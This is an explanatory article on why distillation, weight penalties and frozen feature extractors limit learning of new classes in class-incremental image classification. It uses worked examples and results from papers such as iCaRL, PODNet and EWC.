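# Why distillation, parameter penalties and frozen networks can hinder adaptation in class-incremental learning

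## What is asked of a network that learns classes in sequence?

In class-incremental learning, a single image classifier learns its classes one group at a time and must at every stage recognise all the classes it has learned so far. A system that sorts wildlife photographs, for example, might start with fifty species and receive a few more each season. Ordinary neural network training assumes that every class and every image is available from the start. When classes arrive in groups and the earlier images are no longer available, training on the newest group destroys most of the network's ability to recognise the older classes, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

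Most remedies limit how far the network may change by making it imitate an earlier version of itself, penalising changes to its parameters, or freezing old parts and adding new ones. A limit that protects the features of old classes (the internal measurements by which the network tells images apart) may also block the features that new classes need. *EFC++* (Magistri, Trinci and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about networks that start with few classes, where a strict constraint leaves too little room to adapt to new data. Keeping what the network learned earlier is called stability, and learning new material is called plasticity. Improving one often weakens the other, a trade-off known as the stability-plasticity dilemma, which *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces back to work from 1982.

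### CIFAR-100, ten classes at a time

CIFAR-100 is a dataset of small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in 100 classes, with 500 training images and 100 test images per class. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) proposed shuffling the classes once into a fixed order and training on them in equal batches, and ten classes at a time has become a common choice. Each batch is a task. In task 1 the network trains on 5,000 images of ten classes. In task 2 it trains on 5,000 images of ten other classes, and the first 5,000 are no longer available. After task 10 it has to label test images from all 100 classes without being told which task each image comes from.

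That last condition separates class-incremental learning from the easier task-incremental setting, in which the network knows the task and only has to choose among its ten classes. Rebuffi and colleagues also required memory and computation to stay bounded, or to grow very slowly, as classes accumulate. Without this limit, one could simply store every image and retrain on all of them whenever a new class arrived.

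The network has two parts. The feature extractor, or backbone, consists of all layers before the last one and turns an image x into a feature vector φ(x). The classifier is the last layer and holds one weight vector w for each class. It computes each class's score, or logit, as the inner product of w and φ(x), and predicts the class with the highest score. A new task adds ten weight vectors to the classifier, while in most methods the feature extractor stays the same size.

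The simplest approach is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the whole network on whatever images arrive. In *Class-incremental learning* (2020), Masana, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a network on ten tasks of ten classes each. It classified 80.7% of test images correctly after task 1, but only 7.9% after task 10, when it had a hundred classes to choose from. The newest ten classes make up a tenth of the test set, so a network that recognised only those ten would score roughly the same. The confusion matrices of Rebuffi and colleagues, which tabulate true against predicted classes, show this pattern, with their fine-tuned network predicting only classes from the last batch.

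Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both of two tasks when training mixes their images, and fails only when the tasks come one after the other, so the failure is not due to too small a network. On CIFAR-100, Masana and colleagues also tested joint training, which uses the data of all classes at once, and it reached 66.3%. Class-incremental learning does not allow joint training, but it is the natural reference for what an ideal learner could achieve, and some papers call it the oracle.

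Exemplar replay lies between the two extremes. The learner keeps a small set of old images, the exemplars, and mixes them into later training. Rebuffi and colleagues allowed 2,000 images in total for CIFAR-100, which comes to 200 per class after task 1 but only 20 per class after task 10. They chose the images by herding, which picks them one at a time to keep the average feature vector of the chosen images as close as possible to the average over the whole class. In the experiments of Masana and colleagues, fine-tuning with 2,000 exemplars, or 4% of the data, ended at 37.9% accuracy, compared with 7.9% without them. This was still 28 points below joint training.

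### How a class can disappear while its features survive

When a network's accuracy on old classes falls, it often still has the old features, at least in part, and the drop has another cause.

One cause of forgetting is that classifier weights become outdated. The weight vector for "apple" fits the features that apples had at the end of task 1. Training on task 2 changes the feature extractor, so the same photograph of an apple yields a different feature vector, but the weight vector stays the same. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore discarded the classifier at test time and assigned each image to the class whose exemplars had the nearest average features. Because they computed these averages with the current feature extractor, the averages changed along with the features. When classes arrived two at a time, this rule had an average accuracy of 57.0% over the whole sequence, against 36.6%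 for the ordinary classifier using features learned in the same way. With ten classes at a time, the figures were 64.1% and 59.3%. Missing features therefore did not explain some twenty points of the apparent forgetting in the two-class setting.

Another cause is a bias towards recent classes. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, converts the scores into probabilities p that sum to one. Its gradient with respect to a class's score is p − 1 when the image belongs to that class and p when it does not. During task 2 of plain fine-tuning, no image belongs to an old class, so training only pushes the old classes' scores down. Exemplars reduce this bias but don't remove it. In task 10, 2,000 exemplars spread over 90 old classes give about 22 images for each, against 500 for each new class, and Masana and colleagues found that the newest classes still end up with larger weights and bias terms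 in the last layer. Freezing has the opposite effect. When Rebuffi and colleagues fixed the feature extractor after the first ten classes, the network favoured those ten.

The last cause is that the network never trains on old and new classes together. Suppose task 1 contains wolves and bicycles, and task 2 contains foxes and bottles. Fur is enough to separate the classes within each task, and the network is never trained to separate a wolf from a fox. Masana and colleagues call this inter-task confusion. Unlike the other two causes, it may not be fixed by a better last layer, because the features that would separate the two animals may never have formed.

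In the same survey, one method without exemplars, which trains the network to imitate its own earlier outputs, scored 76.6% after ten tasks when the network was given the task of each test image, and 30.2% when it was not. Part of the gap arises because choosing among ten classes is easier than choosing among a hundred. Still, a network that can tell the classes of task 1 apart at the end of the sequence has kept much of what it learned about them.

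*EFC++* defines feature drift as the difference between the vectors that a network computes for the same image before and after further training. Concept drift, by contrast, is a change in the data, as when photographs of a known class begin to look different because a new camera takes them. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025) treats concept drift as a separate demand on the learner, which must adapt to changes in classes it already knows. A constraint that suppresses feature drift protects old classes only as long as those classes keep their appearance. Standard CIFAR-100 experiments contain no concept drift, since each class arrives once and its test images come from the same collection.

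### Warm start and cold start

A sequence of ten equal tasks is a cold start, in which the first task has no more classes than any later one. A warm start puts 40 or 50% of all classes in the first task. For CIFAR-100, Magistri and colleagues list the usual warm starts as 50 classes followed by ten tasks of 5, or 40 classes followed by twenty tasks of 3. Their cold starts are ten tasks of 10 and twenty tasks of 5.

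*On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning* (Kim and Han, 2023) describes three protocols for ImageNet-1K, a dataset of 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training photographs. B500-5step starts with a base of 500 classes and adds 100 in each of five steps. B500-10step starts with the same base and adds 50 in each of ten steps. B0-10step has no separate base and divides the classes into ten tasks of 100. All three allow 20 exemplars per old class.

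A warm start resembles beginning from a decent pretrained network, which gives rigid methods an obvious advantage. The size of that advantage in practice has to be measured experimentally, but part of it follows arithmetically from the definition of final accuracy.

### The measures, on an invented example

The table compares two made-up networks trained on three tasks of equal size, one after another. The first is rigid, so it keeps its old classes but learns new ones badly. The second learns every new task well and then forgets it. Each row gives test accuracy, in per cent, after one stage of training, with every prediction made among all classes seen so far.

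| | Task 1 classes | Task 2 classes | Task 3 classes | All seen so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid, after task 1 | 90 | | | 90 |
| Rigid, after task 2 | 86 | 50 | | 68 |
| Rigid, after task 3 | 86 | 48 | 40 | 58 |
| Forgetful, after task 1 | 90 | | | 90 |
| Forgetful, after task 2 | 49 | 87 | | 68 |
| Forgetful, after task 3 | 35 | 52 | 87 | 58 |

Final accuracy, the accuracy over all classes after the last task, is (86 + 48 + 40) / 3 = 58% for the rigid network and (35 + 52 + 87) / 3 = 58% for the forgetful one. Average incremental accuracy, which Rebuffi and colleagues introduced as a one-number summary, is the mean of the last column over all stages, or (90 + 68 + 58) / 3 = 72% for both networks. Papers report these two measures most often, and the networks score the same on both.

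When tasks differ in size, Magistri and colleagues weight each task's accuracy by its number of classes. In the 50-class warm start on CIFAR-100, the first task counts for half of the final accuracy, so a network that kept 80% on that task and learned nothing afterwards would score 40%. In a cold start with ten equal tasks, a network that did the same would score 8%.

Average forgetting does distinguish the two networks. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the network's best earlier accuracy on a task minus its current accuracy, averaged over all tasks but the last. The rigid network loses 90 − 86 = 4 points on task 1 and 50 − 48 = 2 on task 2, an average of 3. The forgetful network loses 55 and 35, an average of 45.

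Low forgetting is not impressive if the network had little to lose, as with the rigid network's 50% on task 2. *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* (2025) therefore also reports relative forgetting, which divides each loss by the earlier peak to avoid penalising highly plastic models. Here the adjustment makes little difference, giving about 4% for the rigid network and 51% for the forgetful one.

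Plasticity is the accuracy on each task just after the network has learned it, averaged over tasks. The mean of the table's diagonal entries is (90 + 50 + 40) / 3 = 60% for the rigid network and (90 + 87 + 87) / 3 = 88% for the forgetful one.

Intransigence, also from Chaudhry and colleagues, measures a network's inability to learn a new task. For task k, a reference network is trained jointly on tasks 1 to k. Intransigence is the reference network's accuracy on task k's test images minus the incremental network's accuracy on the same images just after it trains on task k. If joint training reaches 84% on task 2 and 80% on task 3, the rigid network's intransigence is 84 − 50 = 34 points on task 2 and 80 − 40 = 40 points on task 3. The forgetful network gets −3 and −7, which would mean that it learned the new tasks better than joint training did.

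Chaudhry and colleagues interpret negative intransigence as a benefit from earlier learning, but in class-incremental learning a bias towards recent classes also produces it. A network that always predicts one of the newest ten classes chooses among only ten, while the joint network has to choose among all the classes. In Chaudhry and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs, the unconstrained network had an intransigence of −0.06 (on a scale where 1 is 100 points) and an average accuracy of 10.2%. The same bias can inflate the plasticity measure, which is accuracy just after learning.

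Large positive intransigence values can also mislead. Chaudhry and colleagues trained a network with a parameter penalty on handwritten digits, two digits per task, and measured an intransigence of 0.8. Storing ten images of each old digit, with the penalty at the same strength, reduced it to 0.05, so most of the apparent inability to learn was confusion between tasks.

Masana and colleagues do not use forgetting as a main metric because accuracy on old classes falls as the network has to choose among more classes, even if it has lost nothing. The accuracy of their joint network, which had every image available throughout, fell from 80.7% on ten classes to 66.3% on a hundred. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) argues that existing forgetting metrics do not measure whether a network can regain its old performance after a few examples, and that plasticity is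 often an afterthought.

None of these measures isolates the feature extractor, the part of the network that the rigidity argument says is harmed. Kim and Han therefore freeze the feature extractor at each stage and train a new classifier on the full dataset, so any remaining loss of accuracy must come from the features.

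## How does imitating an older copy of the network restrict new learning?

Distillation methods save a frozen copy of the network, called the teacher, before each new task. As the current network, called the student, trains on the new classes, an extra loss penalizes differences between its outputs and the teacher's on the same images. Distillation was first used to transfer what a large network had learned to a smaller one, but Rebuffi and colleagues point out that here the transfer happens within one network, between two points in time. Because the student starts as a copy of the teacher, the loss starts close to its minimum, and almost any change to the student's outputs raises it.

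How much distillation restricts new learning depends on whether the loss compares the class scores, the final feature vector, or the feature maps inside the network.

### Matching the class scores

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, were the first to use distillation against forgetting. Their method needs no old images. It runs every image of the new task through the old network and stores the probabilities that this network gives to the old classes. It then adds output units for the new classes, with random weights, and trains only those units until they converge. After this warm-up it trains the whole network on the sum of two losses, the usual cross-entropy on the new labels and a distillation loss on the stored probabilities:

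L = − Σ p_i log q_i, with p_i = exp(a_i / T) / Σ_j exp(a_j / T)

The sum runs over the old classes. Here a_i is the teacher's score for class i, p_i is the resulting probability, and q_i is the student's probability, computed the same way from the student's scores. Raising the temperature T flattens the probabilities. For two classes with scores 4 and 0, the probabilities are 98% and 2% at T = 1, but 88% and 12% at T = 2, so the less likely class has more influence on training. Li and Hoiem chose T = 2 after a search on held-out data, and found that other reasonable ways of comparing the outputs worked almost as well.

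The gradient of this loss with respect to the student's score for class i is (q_i − p_i) / T. Training therefore raises the score when the student's probability for that class, q_i, is lower than the teacher's, p_i. On an image of a new class, this can raise the scores of old classes, while training on the label lowers them.

Suppose the old classes are wolf and bicycle, the new class is fox, and the classifier computes one softmax over all three. For a photograph of a fox, the teacher's scores are 4 for wolf and 0 for bicycle. Partway through training, the student's scores are 2 for wolf, 0 for bicycle and 3 for fox. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes each score at this point, with T = 2. The distillation loss is multiplied by T², as in *Pushing the Limits of Distillation-Based Continual Learning via Classifier-Proximal Lightweight Plugins* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

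| | Teacher's score | Student's score | Push from the label | Push from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 4 | 2 | down 0.26 | up 0.30 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 0 | down 0.04 | down 0.30 |
| Fox | none | 3 | up 0.29 | none |

The label lowers the wolf score because the photograph shows a fox, but distillation raises it because the teacher scored wolf much higher than bicycle. Overall, the wolf score rises slightly. Without the factor T², the distillation push would be only 0.075 and the wolf score would fall, so the outcome depends heavily on how the two losses are weighted. Xu and colleagues describe the losses as "coupled objectives whose gradients can conflict".

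The network can still satisfy both losses by leaving the old scores alone and raising the new one, provided that it has, or can form, features that respond to foxes and not to wolves. For example, if the student's scores were 4, 0 and 8, distillation would be at its minimum and the probability of fox would be 98%. In Li and Hoiem's experiments, each task had a separate set of outputs, so the new labels did not directly affect the old scores, and any conflict had to arise in the layers the tasks shared.

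Rebuffi and colleagues built distillation into iCaRL with a different output function, an independent sigmoid for each class that gives a value between 0 and 1. For old classes, the training target is the teacher's output, whatever the label. If the teacher's output for wolf on the fox photograph is 0.9, the student's target is also 0.9. The loss for that output is 0.33 if the student gives 0.9 too, and 2.08 if the student has correctly learned that the animal is not a wolf and gives 0.1.

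Rebuffi and colleagues measured the effect of distillation by training the same method with and without it on CIFAR-100, keeping the exemplars and the classification rule in both versions. The figures are average incremental accuracy in per cent.

| Classes per task | With distillation | Without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0 | 57.6 |
| 5 | 61.2 | 57.9 |
| 10 | 64.1 | 59.9 |
| 20 | 67.2 | 63.2 |
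| 50 | 68.6 | 65.3 |

Distillation helped by three to four points except with two classes per task, where it hurt by 0.6 points. In that setting the network is trained to imitate an older copy 49 times, and each copy after the first had itself imitated an earlier one. This drop is small, though, and an average over all classes doesn't show whether the new classes or the old ones did worse.

Part of the apparent rigidity may be a bias that the new network learns from the old one. Ahn, Kwak and colleagues (2020), in *SS-IL*, trained a network on ImageNet-1K in ten tasks of 100 classes and recorded what the old network predicted for images of each new task. It overwhelmingly predicted classes from the most recent old task. A new network trained to imitate these predictions learns to favour that task over all earlier ones.

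Their remedy is task-wise distillation, which computes a separate softmax for each old task. Suppose the teacher's scores for the fox photograph are 2 for wolf and 0 for bicycle, both from task 1, and 4 for lorry and 3 for chair, both from task 2. With T = 1, a single softmax gives 90% of the probability to task 2, with lorry alone at 66%. The task-wise targets are 88% wolf against 12% bicycle, and 73% lorry against 27% chair. These targets keep the useful information that the fox looks more like a wolf than a bicycle, but remove the preference for task 2.

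With 20,000 exemplars and no other correction for bias, Ahn and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 53.6% without distillation, 54.7% with distillation over a single softmax and 56.8% with task-wise distillation. In top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as right if the true class is among the five highest scores, the single softmax did worse than no distillation (77.3% against 78.8%). Their full method also splits the cross-entropy loss, so that images of new classes no longer lower the scores of old classes, such as wolf and bicycle in the fox example, and it guarantees a minimum share of exemplars in every training batch. With these two changes, the single softmax reached 64.5% and the task-wise version 65.3%, so correcting the bias narrowed the gap between them from 2.1 points to 0.8.

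### Matching the final features

Feature distillation skips the classifier and compares the feature vectors of the two networks. In its simplest form the loss is the squared distance

L = ‖φ_old(x) − φ_new(x)‖²

which adds up the squared change in every coordinate.

In *Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing* (LUCIR), Hou and colleagues (2019) use a version that ignores the length of the feature vectors. They call it the less-forget constraint and intend it to preserve the geometric arrangement of the old classes. *Single image calibration using knowledge distillation approaches* (2022), which borrows the constraint for a regression problem, scales both feature vectors to length one and writes the loss as one minus their inner product, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The loss is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite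 directions. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is twice this loss, so the two forms differ only in whether they penalize a change in length.

LUCIR also strengthens the constraint over time. It scales the loss weight by the square root of the ratio of classes seen so far to classes in the current task. On CIFAR-100 with ten classes per task, this factor is about 3.2 in the last task. If classes arrive one at a time, it approaches 10. Splitting the same classes into more, smaller tasks therefore leaves the network much more tightly constrained by the end.

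### What each loss leaves free

A network with two features shows how the two kinds of loss differ. Its old classes are wolf and bicycle, with weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the old classifier reads only the first coordinate. Photographs of wolves have the features (2, 0), and so do photographs of foxes, because nothing in the first task required the network to tell the two animals apart. No classifier can separate classes with identical features, so to learn foxes, the feature extractor has to move them, for example to (2, 3). With a new weight vector (0, 1) for fox, a fox at (2, 3) scores 3 for fox and 2 for wolf, while a wolf at (2, 0) still scores 2 for wolf and 0 for fox.

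The move leaves the old scores of a fox photograph at 2 and −2, so logit distillation adds no penalty. Feature distillation does penalise the move, even though the new class needs it. The squared-distance loss is (2 − 2)² + (3 − 0)² = 9, and the cosine loss is 1 − 2/√13, or about 0.45.

Training ends in a compromise between the two losses. Suppose the fox weight vector stays at (0, 1) and the squared distance has a weight of 1. The sum of the losses is then lowest when the fox features have moved only to about (1.64, 0.39), which gives fox a score of 0.39 and wolf a score of 1.64, so the answer is wrong. If the fox weight vector is instead (0, 10), the features end up at about (1.96, 0.43), no further from where they started, but the fox score is 4.3 and the answer is right. The new class can therefore still be learned, but the constraint keeps its features close to those of the old class,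 and ordinary variation between photographs can easily exceed so small a difference.

The same reasoning works for larger networks. A softmax depends only on differences between scores, and C old classes have C − 1 independent differences. Each difference is an inner product of the features with a fixed vector, so logit distillation with a fixed old classifier restricts an image's features along at most C − 1 directions. With ten old classes and 512 features, at least 503 directions remain free. The squared-distance loss restricts all 512, and the cosine loss restricts everything but the length. Task-wise distillation restricts slightly fewer directions than a single softmax, because each task has one fewer independent difference than it has classes. For 90 old classes in nine tasks, it restricts at most 81 directions, compared with 89 for a single softmax. iCaRL's sigmoid outputs restrict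 up to 90, because each score has its own target.

This count makes logit distillation look less restrictive than it is in some common experiments. The ResNet-32 that most CIFAR-100 studies use has only 64 features. In a sequence of ten-class tasks, there are more than 64 old classes from task 8 onwards, and logit distillation may then restrict every direction too. On ImageNet-1K with 512 features and 100 classes per task, this can happen from task 7. Each new task's classifier weights also use directions that were free before, and because the next teacher includes those weights, distillation then restricts those directions as well. However, most methods keep training the old classifier weights, which gives the features somewhat more freedom than the count suggests.

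The free directions also explain why a network trained with logit distillation can still forget. The loss allows a wolf photograph to drift from (2, 0) to (2, 3) as well. Its old scores would stay the same, but its new fox score of 3 would exceed its wolf score of 2. Feature distillation penalises this drift, at least for images similar to those in training. Later work weights each direction by its importance to the old classes, which keeps some of the freedom of logit distillation and some of the protection of feature distillation.

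Li and Hoiem's experiments fit the ordering. They started from networks trained on ImageNet or on Places365, a dataset of about 1.6 million scene images, and added smaller datasets as new tasks. They tested fine-tuning, a frozen feature extractor and Less Forgetting Learning, which discourages changes in the features and keeps the old classifier fixed. The table gives accuracy on one new task, recognising bird species.

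| | Starting from ImageNet | Starting from Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.0 | 35.8 |
| Logit distillation | 57.7 | 34.8 |
| Feature distillation | 55.1 | 33.1 |
| Frozen features | 52.5 | 22.5 |

With the same network architecture, feature distillation did worse than logit distillation on the new task in all seven pairs of datasets, by 0.4 to 2.6 points, and frozen features did worse by 0.5 to 12.3 points. More surprisingly, logit distillation did better than fine-tuning on the new task in four of the seven pairs and equally well in another. Li and Hoiem suggest that preserving the old outputs acts as a regulariser, which reduces overfitting.

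This is evidence that imitation can help new learning, but it comes from favourable conditions. The starting networks had learned from more than a million images, and most new tasks had fewer than 6,000, so overfitting was a bigger danger than rigidity. The network was also given the task that each test image belonged to. Li and Hoiem compared the two kinds of distillation more fairly by varying the weight of their loss to hold old-task accuracy equal. Logit distillation then beat feature distillation on one pair of datasets and did about as well on another.

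### Matching feature maps inside the network

Many layers produce the final features, so constraining only those features leaves the earlier layers free to reorganise. *PODNet* (Douillard, Cord and colleagues, 2020) constrains the earlier layers too. It uses a ResNet, which processes an image in a few successive stages. Each stage outputs a stack of channels, and each channel is a small grid of numbers that shows where in the image some pattern occurs. PODNet takes these stacks from the teacher and the student at the end of every stage.

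PODNet, by Douillard and colleagues, sums the values in the stacks before comparing them, instead of comparing them number by number. For each channel, it squares the values and adds them up along the width, which gives one number per row. It scales the resulting vector to length one and takes the squared distance between the teacher's vector and the student's. It then does the same along the height to get one number per column, and adds the two distances. The total loss averages this spatial term over the stages and adds a distillation term for the final feature vector. The spatial and final terms have weights of 3 and 1 on CIFAR-100, and 8 and 10 on ImageNet. PODNet also multiplies both terms by LUCIR's factor, which grows with the number of classes.

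A loss that compares sums does not penalise changes that leave those sums the same. Suppose a 2 by 2 grid has ones at the top left and bottom right and zeros elsewhere. If the student moves the ones to the top right and bottom left, all row and column sums stay the same and the spatial loss is zero, while a number-by-number comparison penalises all four positions. If a grid has a single 1 and the student moves it from the top left to the bottom right, the row and column sums change, so the spatial loss penalises the move. Comparing only the total over the whole grid would not, because the total is still 1. In an 8 by 8 grid, a number-by-number comparison constrains 64 values per channel, row and column sums constrain at most 15 independent values, and the total constrains one.

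Douillard and colleagues tested these options on CIFAR-100, starting with 50 classes and adding the others one at a time. The table shows average incremental accuracy in per cent for the network's trained classifier.

| Comparison of feature maps | With the final-feature term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 40.8 |
| Every number | 52.3 | 40.8 |
| Sums over channels | 54.6 | 50.3 |
| Sums over the whole grid | 56.0 | 53.9 |
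| Sums along the width only | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Sums along the width and along the height | 58.0 | 57.6 |

The strictest loss never improved accuracy, and with the nearest-mean rule in place of the trained classifier, it lowered accuracy from 53.3% to 49.7%. Loosening the constraint did not always help, however. Sums over the whole grid leave more freedom than row and column sums, but they gave lower accuracy.

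As expected, both constraints lowered accuracy on new classes. Compared with the final-feature term alone, the strict comparison raised accuracy on the oldest classes by 5 points and lowered accuracy on the newest by 2. Using row and column sums instead raised accuracy on the oldest classes by 7 points and lowered accuracy on the newest by only 0.2. So a well-chosen constraint protected old classes with almost no measured loss of accuracy on new ones. This test was mild, since the network started with half of all classes and each later task added only one. Douillard and colleagues expected the network to drift slowly in such small tasks. They also report that a high weight on the distillation losses drastically reduces forgetting but degrades the capacity to learn new classes. These figures don't separate the effect on the features from the effect on the classifier, as retraining the classifier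 on frozen features would.

### A teacher outside its range

In methods without exemplars, the teacher processes only images of the new classes, about which it has learned nothing. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that these images may be a poor sample of the old task's domain. In their most extreme test, a network trained on ImageNet photographs had to learn handwritten digits. Its ImageNet accuracy ended at 49.8%, compared with 57.1% for the network with frozen features. When the new task used bird photographs, the gap was only 2.3 points. Matching the teacher on pictures of digits evidently does little to preserve what the network computes for pictures of dogs. In such cases, distillation somewhat restricts how the student can respond to the new images but does little to protect the old classes.

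Batch normalisation, a layer used in most image networks, can also make the teacher and student differ even when their weights are identical. The layer subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. During training, it computes both from the current batch of images and keeps running averages for later use. The frozen teacher uses the averages from earlier tasks, while the student uses the statistics of the new images. If a channel had a mean of 0 on the old images and has a mean of 2 on the new ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, an input of 3 becomes 3 in the teacher and 1 in the student. The distillation loss penalises this difference as if it were forgetting, so training changes the student's weights to compensate.

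In *Adapt Your Teacher*, Szatkowski, Pyla and colleagues let the teacher update its normalisation statistics on the new images while its weights stayed frozen. In exemplar-free tests on CIFAR-100 with a single-softmax distillation loss, this raised average incremental accuracy from 42.5% to 45.3% with ten equal tasks and from 31.9% to 37.1% with twenty. When the first task held half of the classes and 25 small tasks followed, accuracy rose from 17.6% to 26.2%.

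However, the fix lowered accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet when the first task contained half of the classes and ten tasks followed. The drop was small for the single softmax (57.9% to 57.2%) and larger for iCaRL's sigmoid loss (56.2% to 52.1%). Szatkowski and colleagues note that a large first task already gives the network good features and representative statistics. They suspect that the sigmoid loss has a separate problem, because it is nearly insensitive to differences between scores that are far from zero.

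Two of their further tests support the explanation. In one, they trained the teacher on the new data in several ways, which helped only when the teacher's statistics could change. With the statistics fixed, accuracy stayed within about 0.1 points of the 42.2% that ordinary distillation reached. In the other, they added noise to the images of every second task, and the fix helped more as the noise got stronger.

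The fix lowered the distillation loss but left the cross-entropy loss on the new classes unchanged. In the twenty-task run, average forgetting fell from 34.7 to 24.9 points. The mismatch therefore seems to have harmed the old classes more than it slowed the learning of new ones. Szatkowski and colleagues expect methods that store enough exemplars to need the fix less, because old images in the training data keep the two sets of statistics closer together.

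### A slower fall in the training loss

Few studies have looked at how imitation affects learning during training. *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does so with CLIP, a network trained on a very large number of captioned images. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a short text such as "A photo of a wolf". The researchers kept CLIP's original weights frozen and trained small additional weight matrices.

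They trained this network in three ways and plotted the cross-entropy loss on the current task's ordinary images. The first run used only the labels. The second added logit distillation over the old classes, applied directly to the new images. Its loss fell more slowly and stayed noticeably higher, both on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The third applied the same kind of distillation to a small set of altered images instead, and its loss stayed close to that of the labels-only run.

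To make the altered images, He and colleagues picked the five new images that the old network placed closest to each old class. They changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range to move the image's features towards that class. Each altered image still looks like the original photograph, but the old network gives it features typical of the old class.

Their CIFAR-100 accuracy results are consistent with this. Without distillation, the network averaged 89.8% accuracy on newly learned tasks and had a final accuracy of 77.0% over all classes. The table shows how these accuracies change, in percentage points, when distillation uses images from different sources.

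| Images used for distillation | Newly learned tasks | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All new images | −2.8 | +1.5 |
| A small random sample of new images | −2.7 | +1.5 |
| The new images closest to the old classes | −1.4 | +3.1 |
| The same images after alteration | −0.5 | +5.8 |
| Real old images | −0.8 | +7.0 |
| Images generated from the old class names | −3.8 | −3.5 |

Every row used the same loss, but performance on new tasks fell by anywhere from half a point to almost four points. The number of new images made little difference. Much of the drop seems to come from imitating the teacher on images that have little to do with the old classes, as every distillation method that stores no exemplars does.

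Distillation tends to weaken the bias towards recent classes, so some of the 2.8-point difference in accuracy may come from weaker bias rather than reduced learning. This is less of a concern for the training curves, because He and colleagues computed the cross-entropy loss only over the classes of the current task. For the same reason, the labels in this experiment did not directly push the old-class scores up or down, unlike in the example of the fox. The slowdown must have come through the weights that old and new classes share. This experiment cannot show how large the slowdown would be in a network that learns its features from scratch and has more to learn from each task than CLIP does.

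## How do penalties on changing parameters restrict new learning?

Distillation leaves the weights free as long as the network's outputs or features stay similar. A parameter penalty instead acts on the weights themselves, and it needs neither a teacher network nor old images during later training. The simplest version treats every weight alike:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here L_new is the loss on the new task, θ_i is a weight, θ*_i is its value at the end of the previous task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

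Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, gave a reason why such a penalty might be harmless. Large networks have many weight settings that perform equally well, so a good solution for the new task probably lies close to the old one. They tested the uniform penalty on permuted MNIST, a series of tasks in which a network classifies handwritten digits whose pixels are shuffled differently for each task. The network forgot the first task much less than under ordinary training, but it could not learn the second properly because the penalty protects all weights equally, "leaving little spare capacity for learning on B", the second task.

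### Weighting the penalty by importance

Their alternative, Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), holds a weight tightly only if the old task depends on it. The derivation starts from Bayes' rule. If A and B are the data of the old and the new task, then

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is minus the loss on the new task, and the last term does not depend on the weights. All the information needed about the old task is therefore in p(θ | A), the probability of each weight setting given the old data.

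No one can compute this distribution exactly for a neural network, so EWC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the old solution θ*. At θ* the slope of log p(θ | A) is zero, so the first term of its Taylor expansion that matters is quadratic:

−log p(θ | A) ≈ constant + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ F (θ − θ*)

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to the weights θ. The average is over old images x and labels y drawn from the network's predictions. Near a minimum, F equals the second derivative of the loss, so it measures how steeply the old loss rises as the weights move away.

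For a million weights, F has a million million entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, F_i, which is the average squared gradient for weight i:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

With this penalty, the network in the digit experiment learned the second task well without forgetting the first. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), who replicated the study under the same title, also found much less forgetting than with ordinary training, but the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

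EWC measures importance at a single point, the end of training. Synaptic Intelligence, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) introduced in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, measures it along the whole training path. At each step it multiplies the change in a weight by the negative gradient to estimate how much that weight contributed to the fall in the loss. It then adds up these contributions and divides by the square of the weight's net change over the task. If a single weight has old loss ½hθ² and training moves it a distance d to its optimum, its contribution is ½hd² and its importance is h/2. Multiplying this importance by the square of any later change in the weight gives the old loss exactly.

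Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Memory Aware Synapses* (MAS) that this rule underestimates the importance of weights in a pretrained network that matter but barely change. MAS measures a weight's importance by how much a small change to it affects the squared length of the network's output vector, rather than the loss. This requires no labels, so users can compute importance on whatever images the system encounters in operation. For example, the network behind a surveillance camera with a fixed view could forget how to handle other views, freeing capacity for new tasks.

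### How far a weight can move

A network with one weight shows what the penalty costs. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and the new task would be best served by 1, with a loss of ½a(θ − 1)². The curvature a says how much the new task cares about the weight. Adding the penalty ½λFθ² and setting the derivative to zero gives

θ = a / (a + λF)

The table shows this for a = 1.

| Penalty λF | Distance covered to the new optimum | New-task loss that remains |
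|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 10% | 81% |
| 99 | 1% | 98% |

Because the loss on the new task grows with the square of a weight's distance from its best value for that task, moving the weight halfway there removes three quarters of the loss. A moderate penalty therefore restricts new learning fairly little.

An example with two weights shows the advantage of EWC over a uniform penalty. If the old task uses only the first weight, a uniform penalty of 9 lets each weight move 10% of the way to its best value for the new task. With EWC importances of 9 and 0, the first weight still moves 10% of the way, but the second can move all the way.

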